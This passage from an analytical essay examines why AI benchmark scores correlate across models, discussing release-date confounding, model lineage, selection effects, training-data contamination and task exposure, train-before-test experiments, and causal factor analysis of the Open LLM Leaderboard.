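Newer models are better than older ones at most things, so any two tests that cover models released over a long period will tend to rank them similarly. In the data behind Epoch AI's correlations, METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank Opus 4.5 higher. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of other tests.

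Differences in release date alone can produce a strong correlation between two tests. Suppose average scores on both tests rise ten points a year, while the scores of models released in the same year vary independently on each test with a standard deviation of five points. The two tests are then uncorrelated within any one year, but pooling equal numbers of models from two successive years gives a correlation of 0.5, and pooling six successive years gives 0.92.

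Someone choosing between current models needs to know how well two benchmarks correlate among models released in the same year. Epoch AI suspects that its own figures, which span several years, are a poor guide to this. METR's time horizons and the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark correlate highly over the whole period, although current models do differ on them. An evaluator who used one as a proxy for the other would correctly conclude that 2025's models beat 2019's, but might learn little about which of two new models is better.

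Release date matters only as a proxy for computing power, better training methods, better data and greater task exposure. Holding parameter count fixed doesn't remove the effect of date, because a recent small model often beats an older one several times its size. Comparing only models released within the same few months works better, but it leaves fewer models and a narrower range of scores.

### Lineage

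Most entries on a public leaderboard are existing base models that somebody has fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller set of data), merged with another model, or compressed. They inherit most of what the base model had learned, so a few base models appear in the table repeatedly under different names, which Hardy and colleagues call "pseudo-replication".

Biologists had this problem first. In 1985, Joseph Felsenstein pointed out that related species are not independent observations in comparisons of traits. Arcadia Science's *Phylogenies and biological foundation models* (2025) explains his argument with an example in which two ancestors each have 100 identical daughter species. A researcher who treats the 200 species as independent observations really has only two.

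Fine-tuned siblings differ, so each adds some information. The standard way to calculate how much is to divide the number of observations by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of members in each family and *ρ* is the correlation between them. The result is the effective sample size. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the formula to test prompts written from shared templates. With 25 prompts per template and a *ρ* of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size is about 29% of the number of prompts.

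That formula is for an average. To check whether two tests are correlated at all, we replace *ρ* with the product of the two scores' within-family correlations. Suppose there are 4,500 models in 45 families of 100, with a within-family correlation of 0.7 on both tests. The product is 0.49 and the design effect is 49.5, so the 4,500 models carry about as much information as 91 independent ones. The standard error of a correlation near zero is then about 0.105, rather than the 0.015 we would get by treating all the models as independent. A correlation of 0.1 would look highly significant with the smaller standard error, but it could easily be noise.

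Clustered standard errors make this correction from the data by allowing errors to be correlated among models in the same family. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026), a study of simulated psychiatric patients, clustering by model and demographic group made the standard errors 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The method needs a fair number of clusters, and that study had only four models, too few by its own account for a trustworthy interval. A leaderboard with thousands of entries can have a similar problem if most of them descend from a handful of base models.

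Clustering also doesn't change the correlation itself. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) notes that clustering changes the standard errors and significance in its regressions but not the coefficients. If a good base model raises its descendants' scores on both tests, lineage is a confounder, and a correlation of 0.8 produced this way is still 0.8 after clustering.

To remove that influence, researchers can compare models within families by subtracting the family's mean from each member's score on each test, then correlating what remains. *Auditing Metrics for Synthetic Data Utility* (2026) did this for 21 datasets in seven families to check a score meant to predict a dataset's usefulness. The correlation was 0.83 when pooled, 0.89 between family means and only 0.52 within families. For one rival score, the correlation fell from 0.68 between families to 0.24 within them, so most of its apparent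 predictive power came from differences between families.

However, a low correlation within a model family doesn't rule out a shared representation. Models in the same family inherit the same internal mechanisms, so comparing them holds the representation nearly fixed.

### A correlation that reverses

Grouping data can even reverse the sign of a correlation, an effect called Simpson's paradox. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) contains a real case. The study tested whether the similarity between a model's representations of two African languages predicts how well training in one language carries over to the other, on the task of finding names of people and places in text. It used three models and 132 language pairs, which gave 396 data points, one for each model and language pair.

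| Models included | Correlation | Average similarity measure | Average task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | −0.18 | | |
| AfriBERTa | +0.60 | 0.035 | 0.35 |
| AfroXLM-R | +0.37 | 0.010 | 0.55 |
| Serengeti | +0.51 | 0.004 | 0.52 |

Within every model, higher proxy values went with better transfer. But AfriBERTa had by far the highest average on the proxy and the lowest on the task, and this alone made the pooled correlation negative. Someone who saw only the pooled correlation would have discarded a useful proxy or taken high values as a sign of poor transfer. The same reversal could occur if the data points were fine-tuned models grouped by base model, instead of language pairs grouped by model.

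### Finding out which models are related

All of these corrections require knowing who is related to whom, and developers don't always say. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, adapted a method from population genetics to infer it from models' outputs:

1. Cut off pieces of mathematics or code partway through, and have each model continue them. The researchers settled on 128 pieces with 32 attempts at each.
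2. Record the first four characters of each continuation, and count how often each model produces each one.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between two models' tables of frequencies. It is 1 if the tables match and 0 if the models never produce the same continuation.
4. Take minus the logarithm of the similarity as the distance, and build a family tree from the distances.

If two models give the same continuation half the time and otherwise each consistently gives a different one, their similarity is 0.5 and their distance is 0.69.

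Yax and colleagues applied the method to 111 open models and 45 closed ones, and the trees largely matched the known families. For five Mistral models, the branches were exactly right. The distances also helped predict benchmark scores. Because scores can be highly correlated within a family, the researchers always tested their predictions on a family left out of the fitting. The predictions still worked, which suggests that the distance measures more than descent. Models of similar strength probably continue a text in similar ways, whether or not they are related.

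*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines how often models give the same wrong answer, using data from over 350 models. Two good models will agree on many questions because both are right, so agreement when both are wrong is more revealing. Among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both erred, compared with 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong options. Among 349 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the corresponding figures were 42% and 13%.

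Lineage explains part of why models give the same wrong answers. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company, and another 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. Some pairs appeared to have an undisclosed connection. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

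But accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they had different developers and architectures. Kim and colleagues suggest that models may be converging. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain the agreement. As models improve, correct answers marked wrong would make up a larger share of their "errors", and good models would agree on those answers.

Treating each model family as an independent cluster overstates the amount of independent evidence. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine AI judges from seven families provided only about as much information as two independent judges, because they made the same mistakes.

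Lineage is still visible in more recent models, though less strongly. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared the answers of 105 models, 93 of which had at least one relative in the sample. Of those 93, 56 gave answers most similar to a relative's. About 43 would be expected to do so based only on the models' general tendencies to give common or rare answers.

Shared lineage may weaken the predictive claim only modestly. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) predicts a model's full benchmark score from a tenth of the questions. Nearly all the variants of the method it compares did only slightly worse on model families left out of the training data, such as Qwen or IBM's Granite. But this task is easier than predicting one ability from another, because the questions come from the same benchmark as the score.

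### Which models get released

Someone chose each result that appears in a leaderboard table. Before one release, Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a platform where people vote between models, and published the best. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) uses this case to study how such selection affects scores.

The top score among many model variants is partly due to luck. If 27 equally good variants had independent chance errors, the top one would score about two standard errors above its true level. Sibling variants have correlated errors, which reduces the expected inflation to about 1.5 standard errors at a correlation of 0.46 and about 0.6 at 0.90.

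Yang and Chen found that the correlation between scores within one family of five fine-tuned models depended on how they calculated it. The models took MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, and the arithmetic test GSM8K, which has 1,319. When all the questions were pooled, the correlation was 0.90. When the two tests were given equal weight, as on a leaderboard, the correlation between the models' average scores was 0.46. It was lower because GSM8K, the shorter and much noisier test, contributed 91% of the chance variation in the average, and the models were less alike on it.

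When a developer chooses a variant for its score on test A, luck inflates that score but does not carry over to test B. This weakens the correlation between the tests and makes A look like a worse proxy than it would be for unselected models.

Selecting models on both tests can make the correlation between them negative. In Section 1's example, this happened to two unrelated skills because developers released only models that had at least one of them. Sha and Zhao report what may be a real case. MATH and MuSR correlated at +0.50 in their full table, but at −0.64 in a subset of 188 models with published scores for every subtask.

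Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to the subset's different mix of model sizes. Confounding by size cannot explain it, because the correlation was still −0.63 in the subset and +0.32 in the full table when size was held fixed. The two skills might be related differently in large models, which dominate the subset. Selection is another possible explanation, because Sha and Zhao also say that the subset over-represents well-known models, and a model usually becomes well known by being good at something.

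Selection of this kind could produce most of the reversal. Suppose two normally distributed skills correlate at +0.5 among all models, and we keep only the 4% with the highest total, the same share as 188 of 4,576. Among those models, the skills correlate at about −0.43, because a model that is weaker in one skill has to be stronger in the other to reach the cutoff.

### Which benchmarks get built and kept

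People select which benchmarks to include as well as which models. Shalizi argues that intelligence tests correlate because their designers choose ones that do, and the same may be true of AI benchmarks. A benchmark that ranked an obscure small model above the leading ones might be measuring something new, but its makers would probably suspect a fault and revise it.

Near-duplicate benchmarks also raise the average correlation. Sha and Zhao found that BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro ranked models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. They calculated an effective number of dimensions by squaring the sum of the eigenvalues and dividing by the sum of their squares. Six unrelated tests of equal variance would give a value of 6, but the leaderboard's six benchmarks gave 1.7. Dropping MMLU-Pro changed this by less than 0.02, while dropping the instruction-following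 test IFEval changed it by 0.30. Adding more tests like MMLU-Pro would raise the average correlation and adding more like IFEval would lower it, even if the models stayed the same.

Missing scores introduce another kind of selection. Epoch AI excludes models with fewer than four scores from its capabilities index because estimates for them would be too uncertain. Evaluators run more tests on models that are already prominent, so the models that remain are not typical of all models.

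### Why removing the average creates trade-offs

When good measures of scale and date aren't available, researchers often subtract each model's average score and correlate what is left. They assume that the average represents general strength, so any remaining correlation must show more specific links between abilities. This inference is unreliable because the average includes the scores being studied.

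If a study subtracts each model's mean from its five ability scores, the model's five residuals sum to zero, as they roughly did when Krakauer removed the first component. The variance of that sum across models is therefore zero. It also equals the sum of the five residuals' variances and their 20 covariances (counting each pair twice). If every residual has the same variance, the 20 covariances must add up to −5 times that variance, so the average correlation is −5/20, or −0.25. For *k* abilities it is −1/(*k* − 1).

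Regressing each ability on the mean of the five doesn't avoid this. A model's five fitted values still add up to five times its mean, so its residuals still add up to zero.

*A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) used the regression method on nine models that generate videos. It scored them on abstraction, knowledge, perception, spatial reasoning and transformation, and regressed each score on the model's overall mean. The paper gives eight of the ten correlations between the leftovers:

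| Pair | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Knowledge and spatial reasoning | +0.461 |
| Perception and transformation | +0.057 |
| Abstraction and perception | −0.043 |
| Spatial reasoning and transformation | −0.050 |
| Abstraction and spatial reasoning | −0.481 |
| Perception and spatial reasoning | −0.565 |
| Abstraction and transformation | −0.641 |
| Knowledge and perception | −0.757 |

Their average is −0.25, which is what the arithmetic produces when there are no specific links. The paper interprets the negative values as trade-offs, for example in how models allocate capacity between knowledge and perception, and compares the pattern with findings about the human brain. It warns that nine models are too few to trust individual coefficients, but the more basic problem is that the baseline should be −0.25, not zero. By the usual approximate test, neither −0.757 nor +0.461 differs significantly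 from −0.25. One of the nine models is a fine-tuned version of another, so the effective sample is smaller than nine.

A better method is to leave the two abilities being compared out of the average. The analysis of the document-understanding benchmark in section 1 took a similar approach, holding fixed each model's score on the remaining tasks. This removes the built-in negative correlation but brings back some confounding, because an average of a few tests is an imperfect measure of general strength. If five tests each load 0.9 on a general factor and have nothing else in common, any two of them still correlate at about +0.24 when the average of the other three is held fixed. Holding the average of all five fixed gives −0.25. The true value is 0. Before claiming a specific link or a trade-off, a researcher should therefore simulate scores that have only a general factor and check what correlation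 the chosen method produces.

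## Training data as the common cause

Two models of the same size and age can differ greatly in what their developers trained them on. If some developers use data that helps with two tests and others don't, the two scores will correlate, even if nothing inside the models connects the two skills. This can happen in several ways:

- One body of text covers both tests. A collection of programming websites contains beginners' exercises and competition problems, and a model can learn each kind separately.
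- Both tests use the same answer format. Practice at choosing between options A to D helps with a law exam and with a biology exam.
- Test items leak. A developer who copies large parts of the web may pick up the questions and answers of many benchmarks at once.
- A model learns from another model's outputs, which is called distillation. It can take over its teacher's strengths on many tests together.
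- A developer works on many unrelated skills at the same time, as in Epoch AI's "contingent" world.

### Contamination and task exposure

Contamination means that the training data contains test items. Task exposure is a broader term for how much of the training data resembles the test. A model trained on thousands of multiple-choice questions from other exams has high exposure to a multiple-choice test, even without contamination. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, don't regard such training as cheating. But it causes a problem that new or secret questions can't solve, because it can prepare a model for a type of question without including any questions from the test.

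Some training examples are worded differently from a test item but still teach a model how to solve it. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for such examples in part of the public training data of the model Olmo 3. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. Developers' usual filters missed nearly all of these examples, and the best single filter removed only 6.5%.

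Spiesberger and colleagues then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on near-copies of half the items in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the other half. It did not rise on a related set of detective puzzles, but Olmo 3 was close to guessing on those, so they may have been too hard to show any improvement. An effect confined to one benchmark can't by itself make two benchmarks correlate. But if some developers' data contains near-copies of both MBPP and CodeForces problems, as Olmo 3's does, and other developers' data contains neither, scores on the two will correlate.

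Outsiders can rarely check whether a model was trained on test data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, surveyed 30 models and found that the developers of only nine reported how far the training and test data overlapped, four by releasing their training data and five by publishing statistics. So for most models, researchers have to vary the exposure to test data themselves to measure its effect.

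### Newer and older models

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this with 56 base models, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They divided the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after. Around that time, developers began to report practices such as adding questions with model answers to the pretraining data, or choosing the data mix by its effect on benchmark scores.

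The researchers estimated each model's training compute *C* as six times its parameters times its training tokens (the word fragments it was trained on). They then fitted this equation:

accuracy = *r* + *α* × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN*

Here *r* is the accuracy of random guessing, *c* is the point on the compute scale where models begin to beat it, and *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The coefficient *θ*, the newer models' advantage at equal compute, was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on the arithmetic test GSM8K.

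They then fine-tuned all the models on the same material and tested them again. For MMLU this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and the remaining gaps were small and not statistically significant. As a check, they gave only the newer models the learning rate that suited each best. This moved the newer models' estimated advantage on MMLU from −0.5 to +0.5 points, still close to zero.

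The researchers also recreated the gap by fine-tuning copies of the larger pre-2023-cutoff models. The copies beat the originals by slightly more than the newer models had beaten the older ones. This lead disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned both groups further. They also used a classifier to distinguish older models from newer ones by compute and score alone. Its accuracy was 65% for MMLU and 74% for GSM8K, compared with 50% for guessing. After the older models had trained on 64,000 practice examples, its accuracy fell to about 52% on both benchmarks.

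A further experiment helped to separate exposure from contamination. ARC Challenge (school-level questions) and HellaSwag (common sense) normally use a "cloze" format, in which the model sees no list of options and the evaluator checks which answer it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant advantage in this format. When the researchers presented the same questions with lettered options, newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU, and fine-tuning removed the gap. The MMLU gap disappeared in the cloze format. A model that had memorised the answers would probably have done better in both formats, so practice with lettered options is the more likely explanation.

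Such practice could make two multiple-choice tests correlate even if their subjects were unrelated. It would also explain part of the effect attributed to release date in section 3.

Newer models also led on five harder benchmarks, and fine-tuning did not close every gap. Their lead vanished on GPQA and MuSR and lost statistical significance on BBH, but it shrank by only 19% on MMLU-Pro and 33% on the hardest MATH problems, and remained significant on both. The MMLU-Pro gap may have persisted because that benchmark has ten options per question, while most of the practice questions had four. With MMLU-Pro cut to four options, the remaining gap fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. A gap of 1.6 points could still be real, so newer models may have some advantage that practice doesn't explain.

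### The assumptions behind the causal claim

In a causal diagram in the paper's appendix, the date of training affects compute and task exposure, compute may also affect exposure, and all three affect accuracy. Nobody can observe how much exposure a released model has had, but the paper treats fine-tuning as an intervention that sets it to the same level *t* for every model, written do(*T* = *t*). Any advantage newer models keep after fine-tuning is a direct effect of recency. The amount by which fine-tuning shrinks their advantage is the effect that comes through exposure.

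By this method, exposure accounted for 7.1 points of the newer models' advantage on MMLU and 16.8 on GSM8K. The direct effects were −0.4 and 0.0 points. These estimates depend on three main assumptions:

1. The benefit of practice levels off, and the fine-tuning is long enough to reach that level. Otherwise models that started with more exposure would still be ahead in exposure afterwards.
2. Fine-tuning a finished model has much the same effect as mixing similar material into its pretraining data.
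3. Accuracy follows the logarithm of compute in straight segments, with breaks at 10²² and 10²³ operations, and the effects of recency and exposure are simply added to this. A given amount of practice is therefore worth as many points to a small model as to a large one.

The classifier result supports the second assumption, because older models with extra practice looked like newer ones. The third assumption is doubtful, since a model may need to be a certain size before practice helps it.

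The support for the first is partly circular. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite the older models' catching up as evidence that practice had levelled off, but they have to assume it had levelled off to interpret the catching up. The older models could also have caught up because fine-tuning harmed the newer ones. Several newer models did get worse at first, and the researchers had to lower the learning rates for those models.

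The estimates are also imprecise. On GSM8K, the estimated direct effect of 0.0 had a standard error of 3.2 points, so the data are compatible with a real advantage of up to about six points for newer models.

### How unequal exposure can hide an association

Equalising exposure could weaken the correlation between two tests or strengthen it. Suppose that models' abilities on two tests correlate at *r*, and that the effects of exposure on the two scores correlate at *c*. If exposure is unrelated to ability and contributes *v* units of variance for every unit that ability contributes, the scores correlate at

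(*r* + *vc*) / (1 + *v*)

This is a weighted average of the two correlations. Let *v* be 1. If the abilities are unrelated and the exposure effects correlate at 0.8, the scores correlate at 0.4. If the abilities correlate at 0.8 and the exposure effects are unrelated, the scores also correlate at 0.4. These cases look the same on a leaderboard, but we could tell them apart by giving every model the same exposure, because the correlation would fall to 0 in the first case and rise to 0.8 in the second.

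Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ran this experiment with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned every model separately on each benchmark's training questions, producing 1,464 models, and then compared the rankings. The average Kendall's *τ* between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks ranked about 88% of model pairs in the same order on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. The first principal component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%.

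NQ-Open, a test of factual questions without answer options, changed the most. Its average *τ* with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. Someone who saw only the original scores might have concluded that it measured a separate ability. Even without further training, putting five worked examples in the prompt raised the average *τ* across all benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.61.

If shared exposure had produced most of the original correlations, they should have weakened. For these models and tests, differences in exposure apparently lowered the correlations more than they raised them.

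Unequal exposure can't be the whole explanation. The eight Pythia models all trained on 300 billion tokens from the same collection of text, yet the average *τ* among them rose from 0.25 to 0.88 after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, they had probably seen so little material like the tests that many of their answers were close to guesses, and guesses put models in a random order. Fine-tuning then raised their scores enough for real differences to show. Too little exposure can therefore hide an association even when every model has had the same amount.

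### Whether the result reveals a single potential

Zhang and colleagues use "potential" for how well a model does after equal preparation, and conclude that a single hidden factor dominates it. That factor looks a lot like scale. Models' scores on the first component rise with their training compute, and agreement between benchmarks is much lower among models of similar size:

| Models compared | Average *τ* as released | Average *τ* after fine-tuning |
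|---|---|---|
| All 61 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Pythia family, 70 million to 12 billion parameters | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Yi family, 6 to 9 billion | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| All models under 1 billion | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| All models from 7 to under 8 billion | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| All models from 9 to under 10 billion | 0.15 | 0.43 |

The largest Pythia model used about 170 times as much compute as the smallest, and after fine-tuning, the benchmarks rank the Pythia models in nearly the same order. The Yi models differ less than twofold in compute, and there is little agreement between their rankings on different benchmarks.

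Some agreement remains among models of similar size, but these models can still differ in training compute. The group under 1 billion parameters includes Pythia models trained on 300 billion tokens and a Qwen model trained on 2.4 trillion. The results therefore give little evidence of a general ability separate from scale.

Another possible objection is that the fine-tuning itself made the models alike. It certainly brought the rankings of related models closer together. Of the 61 models, 24 are instruction-tuned versions of others in the sample, meaning their developers had trained them further to follow requests. On NQ-Open, the base model Qwen2.5-14B originally ranked second and its instruction-tuned version 24th. After fine-tuning, they ranked third and fourth. The benchmarks might also rank models similarly because they all now measure how well a model responds to one particular training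 recipe.

Zhang and colleagues reply with evidence from before the fine-tuning. They measured each model's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, on articles and posts from 2025 that none of the models could have seen in training. For base models, the ranking by perplexity before fine-tuning agreed with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning at an average *τ* of 0.78, so fine-tuning can't have created the whole ordering. The figure was only 0.51 for instruction-tuned models, whose extra training tends to make them worse at predicting ordinary text. The researchers also left out Google's Gemma models because the software measured their perplexity unreliably. Scale could still be the explanation, since larger models also predict text better.

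Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, partly check this using a different kind of preparation. They trained each model by reinforcement learning, first on one question with a known answer and then on the benchmark's questions without the answers. In the second stage, they rewarded the model for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. The rank correlation between GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics test, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. The higher agreement between the benchmarks therefore does not depend on supervised training data.

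The same paper found that preparation removed most of the advantage of models trained for mathematical reasoning. Preparation raised one Llama base model's score on a set of competition problems from 0.6% to 41%, while the score of a version trained for reasoning fell from 50% to 46%. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, kept a consistent lead. Distillation may therefore pass on abilities as well as familiarity with a type of test. Those abilities could make several scores rise together even after equal preparation.

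Wang and Heckel also show that equal preparation is hard to define. They fine-tuned one model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets in turn, and its accuracy on the competition problems varied by more than 16 points. If some models benefit more from one dataset and others from another, the ranking depends on which dataset the evaluator chooses.

The choice of models and tests also limits the conclusion. The 61 models have at most 14 billion parameters each. Leading commercial models are much larger, and some providers don't easily allow outsiders to fine-tune them. The largest model tested has 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, which gives scale an unusually large influence. Only two of the 24 benchmarks, GSM8K and NQ-Open, require a model to write its own answer.

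Zhang and colleagues also dropped five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models failed to improve with fine-tuning, and another whose original ranking correlated negatively with nearly all the others. They attribute the negative correlations to an unusual prompt, which may be right, but removing benchmarks that correlate poorly with the rest makes finding a single factor more likely. Their result is good evidence about small models on short questions, but it doesn't show whether a single factor would also dominate long tasks such as writing software.

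### Japanese and English training data

Capabilities vary along more than one dimension in a sample of models with more varied training data. In *Why We Build Local Large Language Models*, Saito, Mizuki and colleagues (2024) tested 35 Japanese, English and multilingual base models on 19 Japanese and English benchmarks. They calculated each model's compute budget for each language by multiplying its number of parameters by its number of training tokens in that language.

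The first principal component accounted for 65% of the variance and covered most of the tests in both languages. It correlated at 0.92 with the logarithm of English compute. The second accounted for 15% and had large weights on only three tests, two of which covered knowledge about Japan and one English-to-Japanese translation. It correlated at 0.78 with Japanese compute but at only 0.16 with English compute. Saito and colleagues found similar components when they kept only the 20 models trained from scratch.

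The second component is consistent with the idea that shared training text can make scores correlate. A model trained on more Japanese text will know more about both Japanese history and geography, even if it stores each fact separately. A general command of Japanese is a less likely explanation, because the Japanese reading comprehension test had only a small weight on this component. Japanese text also seems to have helped selectively. Among the smaller models, those that developers had trained further on Japanese generally beat English models on the Japanese tests, but not on coding or arithmetic.

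The first component is harder to attribute to any particular data. Its correlation with total compute, 0.94, was slightly higher than its correlation with English compute, so English text may matter mainly because most of the models trained on a lot of it. Developers who collect Japanese text may also do other things that improve Japanese scores. To isolate the effect of the text, someone would have to train otherwise identical models with and without it.

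The Japanese results also suggest that models would still differ in knowledge after equal preparation. Fine-tuning can teach a model an answer format fairly quickly, but a benchmark's training questions probably contain too few facts to make up for Japanese text missing from the model's original training data. The single factor that Zhang and colleagues found might therefore split in two if their benchmarks included more questions about Japan.

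## What leaderboard data alone can show about causes

Giving every model the same preparation takes many training runs. Leaderboards already hold thousands of scores, and using those alone to work out which capabilities affect which would take much less compute, if it worked. Jin and colleagues tried this with the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard and concluded that general problem solving improves instruction following, which in turn improves mathematics.

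Jin and colleagues treat the fine-tuned models on the leaderboard as a large set of experiments that other people happened to run. They regard fine-tuning, the only difference among the descendants of one base model, as an intervention on the model's capabilities.

### How base models differ

The leaderboard doesn't reliably list base models, so the researchers inferred them from names, architectures and parameter counts. This worked for 3,360 of the 4,576 models. They then ran a principal component analysis on the descendants of each of the eight most common base models.

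Three components covered about 97% of the variance in the whole leaderboard, but the three components differed between some base models. Jin and colleagues measured the distance between the spaces that each base model's components span, where 0 means that two spaces are identical. Five base models (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B) were within 0.03 of one another. Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B were 0.23 to 0.36 away from those five.

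This finding is useful even without a causal theory. The researchers hid some scores of models descended from Qwen2.5-14B, then predicted them using either the whole leaderboard or only the other descendants. Using only the other descendants gave better predictions in 19 of 20 tests. In one test, it cut the typical error from 12.4 points to 7.0.

### How the method finds a causal order

Jin and colleagues assume that *x* = *Gz*. Here *x* is a model's six scores, *z* is its levels of three hidden capabilities, and *G* is a table of weights that is the same for every base model. The capabilities have a causal order:

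*z₁* = *s₁*
*z₂* = *w₂₁z₁* + *s₂*
*z₃* = *w₃₁z₁* + *w₃₂z₂* + *s₃*

Each *s* is a "source", the part of a capability that fine-tuning changes directly. The sources must be independent of one another, while the weights *w* can differ between base models.

An example with two capabilities shows how the method can order them. Suppose test 1 measures the first capability, *x₁*, exactly and test 2 measures the second, *x₂*, exactly. Among the descendants of base model P, *x₂* = 0.5*x₁* + *s₂*, and among those of base model Q, *x₂* = 2*x₁* + *s₂*. The independent quantities are *x₁* and *x₂* − 0.5*x₁* in the first group, and *x₁* and *x₂* − 2*x₁* in the second. Only *x₁* appears in both, so it comes first. If the influence ran the other way, *x₂* would be the common one. The method needs base models that differ in this weight, because if it were 0.5 in both groups, both quantities would be common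 and we couldn't tell which capability came first.

Jin and colleagues call their version Hierarchical Component Analysis (HCA). It works as follows:

1. For each base model, run independent component analysis. This looks for weighted sums of the scores that are statistically independent, which is stricter than uncorrelated. It fails if more than one source is normally distributed, because independent normal variables can be mixed into new ones that are also independent. The result is an unmixing matrix *Mₖ*, which turns scores into sources.
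2. Factor each matrix as *Mₖ* = *BₖH*. The shared matrix *H* turns scores into capabilities, and *Bₖ* turns capabilities into sources. *Bₖ* is lower-triangular, meaning that it has zeros above the diagonal, because a source depends only on its own capability and those upstream.
3. The sources come out in no particular order, so try all six orders for each base model. With four base models there are 1,296 combinations. Keep the one that fits best.

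With a single base model, step 2 always succeeds because the unmixing matrix within the three-dimensional space has nine entries and the factorisation has nine free parameters to match them. With four base models, there are 36 entries to match and only 27 free parameters, so the factorisation can fail to fit the data.

A causal structure is identifiable if no other structure could have produced the same data. In *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2023) proved that a linear causal structure is identifiable from several environments, which here are base models, if there are at least as many environments as capabilities and the structure's weights vary enough between environments. Even then, the capabilities are not fully determined, because each may be mixed with some of the capabilities upstream of it.

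Jin and colleagues measure how badly the data violate the model by calculating how much of each recovered source's variance comes from the wrong independent components. They average this over the three sources and call the result for the worst base model the maximum inexactness coefficient, where zero is a perfect fit. They got 0.04 after dropping Qwen2-7B, which fitted worse than the other four similar base models.

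A coefficient of 0.04 doesn't rule out a sizeable correlation between two sources. If two of three sources each take 4% of their variance from the other, they correlate at 0.39, yet the average over all three is only 0.027. The covariances that Jin and colleagues publish show a similar pattern, with the second and third sources correlating at about 0.39 among Llama-3-8B's descendants and 0.32 among Llama-3.1-8B's. Something outside the causal model apparently affects both sources, and its influence is hard to distinguish from a direct causal effect between the two capabilities.

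### The three capabilities and their names

The final analysis covers more than 1,500 models and gives these weights:

| Base model | General → instructions | General → mathematics | Instructions → mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2.76 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.52 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.00 | −0.20 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.70 | −0.22 | 0.54 |

Taken literally, the middle column means that better general problem solving helps with mathematics only by making the model follow instructions better. That is hard to believe, and one possible explanation is that the names don't fit the factors.

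HCA produces numbered factors, which the researchers named afterwards. They used regression to measure how well each benchmark matched each factor after accounting for the upstream factors. BBH and MMLU-Pro each matched the first factor with an R² of 0.96, the instruction-following test IFEval matched the second at 0.92, and the hardest MATH problems matched the third at 1.00.

But IFEval also matched the third factor at 1.00. Once the two upstream factors are adjusted for, any benchmark will match the third factor perfectly if it depends on that factor and the three factors together reproduce its scores almost exactly. Choosing MATH avoids naming two factors after the same test, but the regression gives no reason to prefer it to IFEval.

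The second factor also reflects more than instruction following, because it is 0.93 times the IFEval score plus 0.77 times the MATH score, minus roughly a quarter of each of the other four scores.

### How well the assumptions hold

A linear model assumes that the same gain in ability always adds the same number of points, which can't always be true because benchmark scores have a floor and a ceiling. The three factors also reproduce GPQA and MuSR scores poorly. With only six benchmarks, few are left for checking what a factor means.

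Using one table of weights for all bases requires a given level of ability to produce the same scores whichever base a model came from. This would not hold if the bases differed in their exposure to the tasks. Jin and colleagues kept only bases with similar principal components, which they acknowledge is necessary but not sufficient. The weights may also change over time. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) later estimated the score that only 2% of fine-tuned models exceed at each level of pretraining compute. For four of the six benchmarks, estimates from one period remained fairly accurate in the next, but on MATH that score kept rising.

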